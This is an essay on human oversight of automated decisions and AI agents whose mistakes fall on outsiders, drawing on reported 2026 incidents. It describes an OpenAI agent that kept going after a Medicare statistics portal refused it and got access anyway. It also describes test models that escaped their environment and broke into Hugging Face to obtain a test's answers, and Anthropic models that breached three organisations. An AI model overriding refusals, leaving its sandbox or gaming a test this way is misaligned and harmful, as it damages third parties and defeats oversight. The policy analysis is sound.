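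Human review also slows useful decisions. Huq mentions that Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. The tool worked very well, but in 2018 the city dropped it under community pressure and let people choose where to look, with far less success. Residents with bad pipes presumably had to wait longer. Whether slowing a decision-maker protects or harms outsiders depends on whether its decisions mostly hurt or help them.

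### Giving the human a particular job

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, object to how lawmakers add people to automated decisions, but take no side on whether people or software should decide. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker worries that software is bad at something, assumes that people are good at it, and adds a person without noticing that the combination has problems of its own, such as reviewers who defer to the software.

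"Humans in the Loop" recommends deciding what role the human reviewer should serve. She may be there to correct errors, take over when a system fails, justify a decision, treat someone with dignity, be accountable, or slow things down. A reviewer who is there to catch errors needs time, evidence and authority, and the decision-maker should measure how many she catches. One who is there to slow down accusations may need none of this. One who is there to be accountable needs real control over the system, or else she becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little control over.

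Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the person and the machine together, as it does with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A regulator could require the landlord to employ a reviewer, limit how many files she handles a day, show her the court record before the score, and test her with rejections already known to be wrong. If she caught only 20% of them, he would have to change the job or find another safeguard.

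## AI agents whose mistakes fall on people who never dealt with them

AI agents such as the one that ran the café in Stockholm can find a supplier, write to it and place an order without anyone directing each step. The people who may suffer from a mistake by tenant-screening software are known in advance, because they have all applied for a flat. But an agent may affect anybody it can reach over the internet, so neither its user nor its developer can list those people beforehand.

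Many agents ask the user to approve some of their actions. Suppose a shop owner's agent drafts 40 payment reminders, and two are addressed to customers who have already paid. Reading all 40 would take $40 worth of her time, and she would catch 60% of the mistakes. A wrong reminder costs her $5 in goodwill and costs the customer $50 in time spent searching old records. On average, reading the drafts would save her $6 and the customers $60. The combined savings exceed the $40 cost of reading, but her own savings don't, so she approves the reminders without reading them.

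When she clicks, she accepts the risk only for herself. The two customers haven't agreed to anything, but they at least know whom to call. Someone harmed by a stranger's agent may have no contract with its user and may not know that software was involved.

The laws on automated decisions mostly don't help either, since an agent that breaks into a company's server hasn't decided anything about anyone.

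### An Australian health statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine during an internal test gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

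The harm was small. The agency's security staff had to investigate, partly overnight, and the government set up a taskforce. Taxpayers paid for the investigation and the taskforce, though they gained nothing from the test.

The delay was more serious. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". If the agent had done lasting damage, Services Australia would have spent at least four weeks unaware of a breach that OpenAI already knew about.

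The government was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public learned of it on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

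Looking up medical spending seems like a very low-risk task, so an approval rule based only on the stakes of the assignment would probably have let the agent proceed without asking anyone. The warning sign came later, when the portal refused the agent access. Albanese complained that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". A rule requiring agents to stop whenever an outsider's system refused them would have addressed this, if the agent had obeyed it.

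### Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did more damage. It began around 11 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published by Hugging Face, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists. It also advised its users, who were a further step removed from OpenAI's test, to replace their own access tokens.

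When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) publicly identified them as its own models on 21 July. It had been testing them without the usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, and they had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI also found that the models had used four accounts on four other services, and said it would continue to notify the owners.

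Hugging Face therefore suffered part of the harm from a test whose results went to OpenAI. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in an article on Mondaq, called the costs that a lab's test imposes on third parties "a classic externality". OpenAI also lost time and some of its reputation, so it had reasons to prevent this, but they weren't strong enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

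The victim of an agent also starts with less information than the company running the agent. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* points out that the target sees only what happened on its own systems, while the operator has the fuller record. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. Smaller victims might not have the equipment for that.

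Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the models did and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. When Jacobs described these requests in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either. It did help with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to models to improve its defences. Those are useful forms of redress, but OpenAI largely chose them itself.

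### What the victims could claim

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic found the cases in a review prompted by the Hugging Face breach. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dated the earliest tests to April, so the public learned of some of the incidents more than three months after they happened. Without the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic might have found them even later.

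It isn't clear what legal claim such organisations have. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company can be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, when an AI agent does the hacking. The article on Mondaq notes that the Act requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also sees a possible gap in UK law, because Parliament passed the relevant act in 1990 without considering people who carelessly release a harmful system.

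Negligence seems more promising. OpenAI didn't need to foresee a particular action to know that running models built for attack, with their safeguards off, was dangerous if the test environment leaked. Selbst's worry that nobody can foresee which of a program's answers will be wrong therefore seems less of an obstacle here. The earlier warning signs would also help a claimant, but the claimant would still have to sue. Delangue told CNN that Hugging Face, a company of about 200 people, had neither the resources nor the wish for a long lawsuit against a leading AI developer, according to the Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). A dentist whose booking system an agent has damaged would probably find it even harder to sue.

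A public interest law group sued instead, Lotz (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The requested order could protect future victims, but it wouldn't compensate Hugging Face for the weekend its staff lost.

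Services Australia hasn't gone to court either. By November the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply, regardless of intent, when a company's model does harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it.

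The government also plans to make AI companies report such incidents, under legislation due in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify victims, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. For people who have never heard of the agent, a duty to notify probably matters more than a right to human review, because they can't ask anyone to correct a mistake they don't know about.

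### When an agent should stop and ask

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to require human approval before high-stakes actions, before irreversible ones such as deleting data or making a payment, when the agent behaves unusually, and wherever the user has set a limit.

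None of these categories depends on who would bear the harm. They cover some harm to outsiders indirectly, since an agent that enters a system outside its assigned work is behaving unusually. But how serious an error seems depends on who bears it. A wrong payment reminder is trivial for the shop owner but may not be for the person who receives it.

Developers' own policies are similar. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI promised that the agent would ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models (2026) goes further in principle. The model is supposed to consider whether a possible harm would fall only on people who have consented to the risk, and it is not supposed to harm third parties on a user's behalf. But the constitution's advice on when to pause for confirmation concerns destructive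 actions, and it is still the user or the business deploying the model who confirms.

So consent affects what the model should be willing to do, but outsiders don't get to approve its actions. A checkpoint could take outsiders into account without contacting them. For example, it could require the agent to get approval before writing to anyone who hasn't dealt with the user before, and require the user to confirm that she has read the message. A user like the shop owner would still gain little from reading it carefully unless she also had to pay for mistakes.

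### How often users say yes

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent accept 93% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are presumably harmless. But a user who sees dozens of harmless requests in an hour has little reason to keep reading them, and automation bias makes careful review even less likely.

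Many users turn off the agent's requests for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and interrupting when something looks wrong.

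This is a sensible way to protect one's own project, but it protects strangers less well because the user watches for the problems she cares about. She will notice if the agent breaks her website, but she may not notice that it is sending thousands of requests to someone else's.

People might read agents' requests for approval if there were fewer of them. Anthropic's study classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, although Anthropic's own model did the classifying. If agents asked only about those, users would see fewer than one request per 100 actions. But this would miss most of what the agent did in the Medicare breach, which was read files. Reading a file can't be undone, because the reader now knows what it contained, but software may well classify it as harmless.

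A fixed limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Knight Capital could have used one to stop its trading program, which didn't search for ways around limits. OpenAI's models, however, got around the restriction that cut them off from the internet. Jacobs notes that some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment rather than a new kind of danger. If they are right, carefully inspecting the environment before the test would have helped more than having a person approve each action during it.

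### The dispute over pace

The same argument applies to far more people in the wider dispute about how quickly companies should develop AI. A developer gains customers and revenue by releasing a stronger model first. But if the model helps someone attack a hospital, or escapes control as OpenAI's test models did, much of the harm will fall on people who never used it. Some of them, such as Australian voters, can't even vote on the American policy that governs the developer.

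Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the letter *Pacing the Frontier* makes a similar argument. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Coordination matters because a company that slows down alone bears the whole cost, while its rivals can take its customers and create the same risks. This is worse than the landlord's position, because applicants at least benefit when he pays for a review.

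The reasoning doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, though outsiders have some reason to be suspicious because his company would also benefit if its competitors had to slow down.

President Trump opposes slowing down and has vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Companies sometimes delay models voluntarily, but one delay at Meta doesn't show that they would also do so when the harm would fall mostly on others.

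The best argument against slowing down is that delay also harms people. Suppose AI would help develop a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If it arrives six months late, 5,000 people die who would have lived, and they didn't agree to the delay any more than Hugging Face agreed to the test. If the delay is meant to prevent a disaster that would kill 10 million people, it saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points. Six months of testing that lowered it by a whole point would easily be worthwhile, but people who expect the time to be wasted, or a less careful rival to use it to catch up, will think the delay would cause deaths without preventing any.

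Nobody can estimate that reduction well, and each side can choose a number that suits it. This is a reason not to let the developer choose the number alone, since it profits from speed.

### Evaluators from outside

Agents do too much work for people to check it all file by file. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions from a single weekend. Approving them at 30 seconds each would have taken about 142 hours, and a company could spend that much staff time on its most dangerous tests. But OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Checking just one billion runs at 10 seconds each would take about 1,400 people a year.

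The embedded evaluators Dario Amodei proposed would assess the system rather than its individual actions. Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too, as ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported. Australia wants its AI Safety Institute to assess models independently, and a regulator to have the power to penalise companies that refuse.

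Unlike most human reviewers, these evaluators wouldn't be employees of the organisation they check. But a company can withdraw access from an evaluator it invited in if she causes trouble, so a regulator with legal powers is in a stronger position. Both would need enough skilled people, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan.

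Outside evaluators would also have to protect the public from their own tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their abilities, and Anthropic's reached three organisations in the same way. To find out whether a model can attack a hospital, an evaluator has to let it try to attack something. The hospital's patients have no more say in an outside evaluator's test than they would in one run by the developer.
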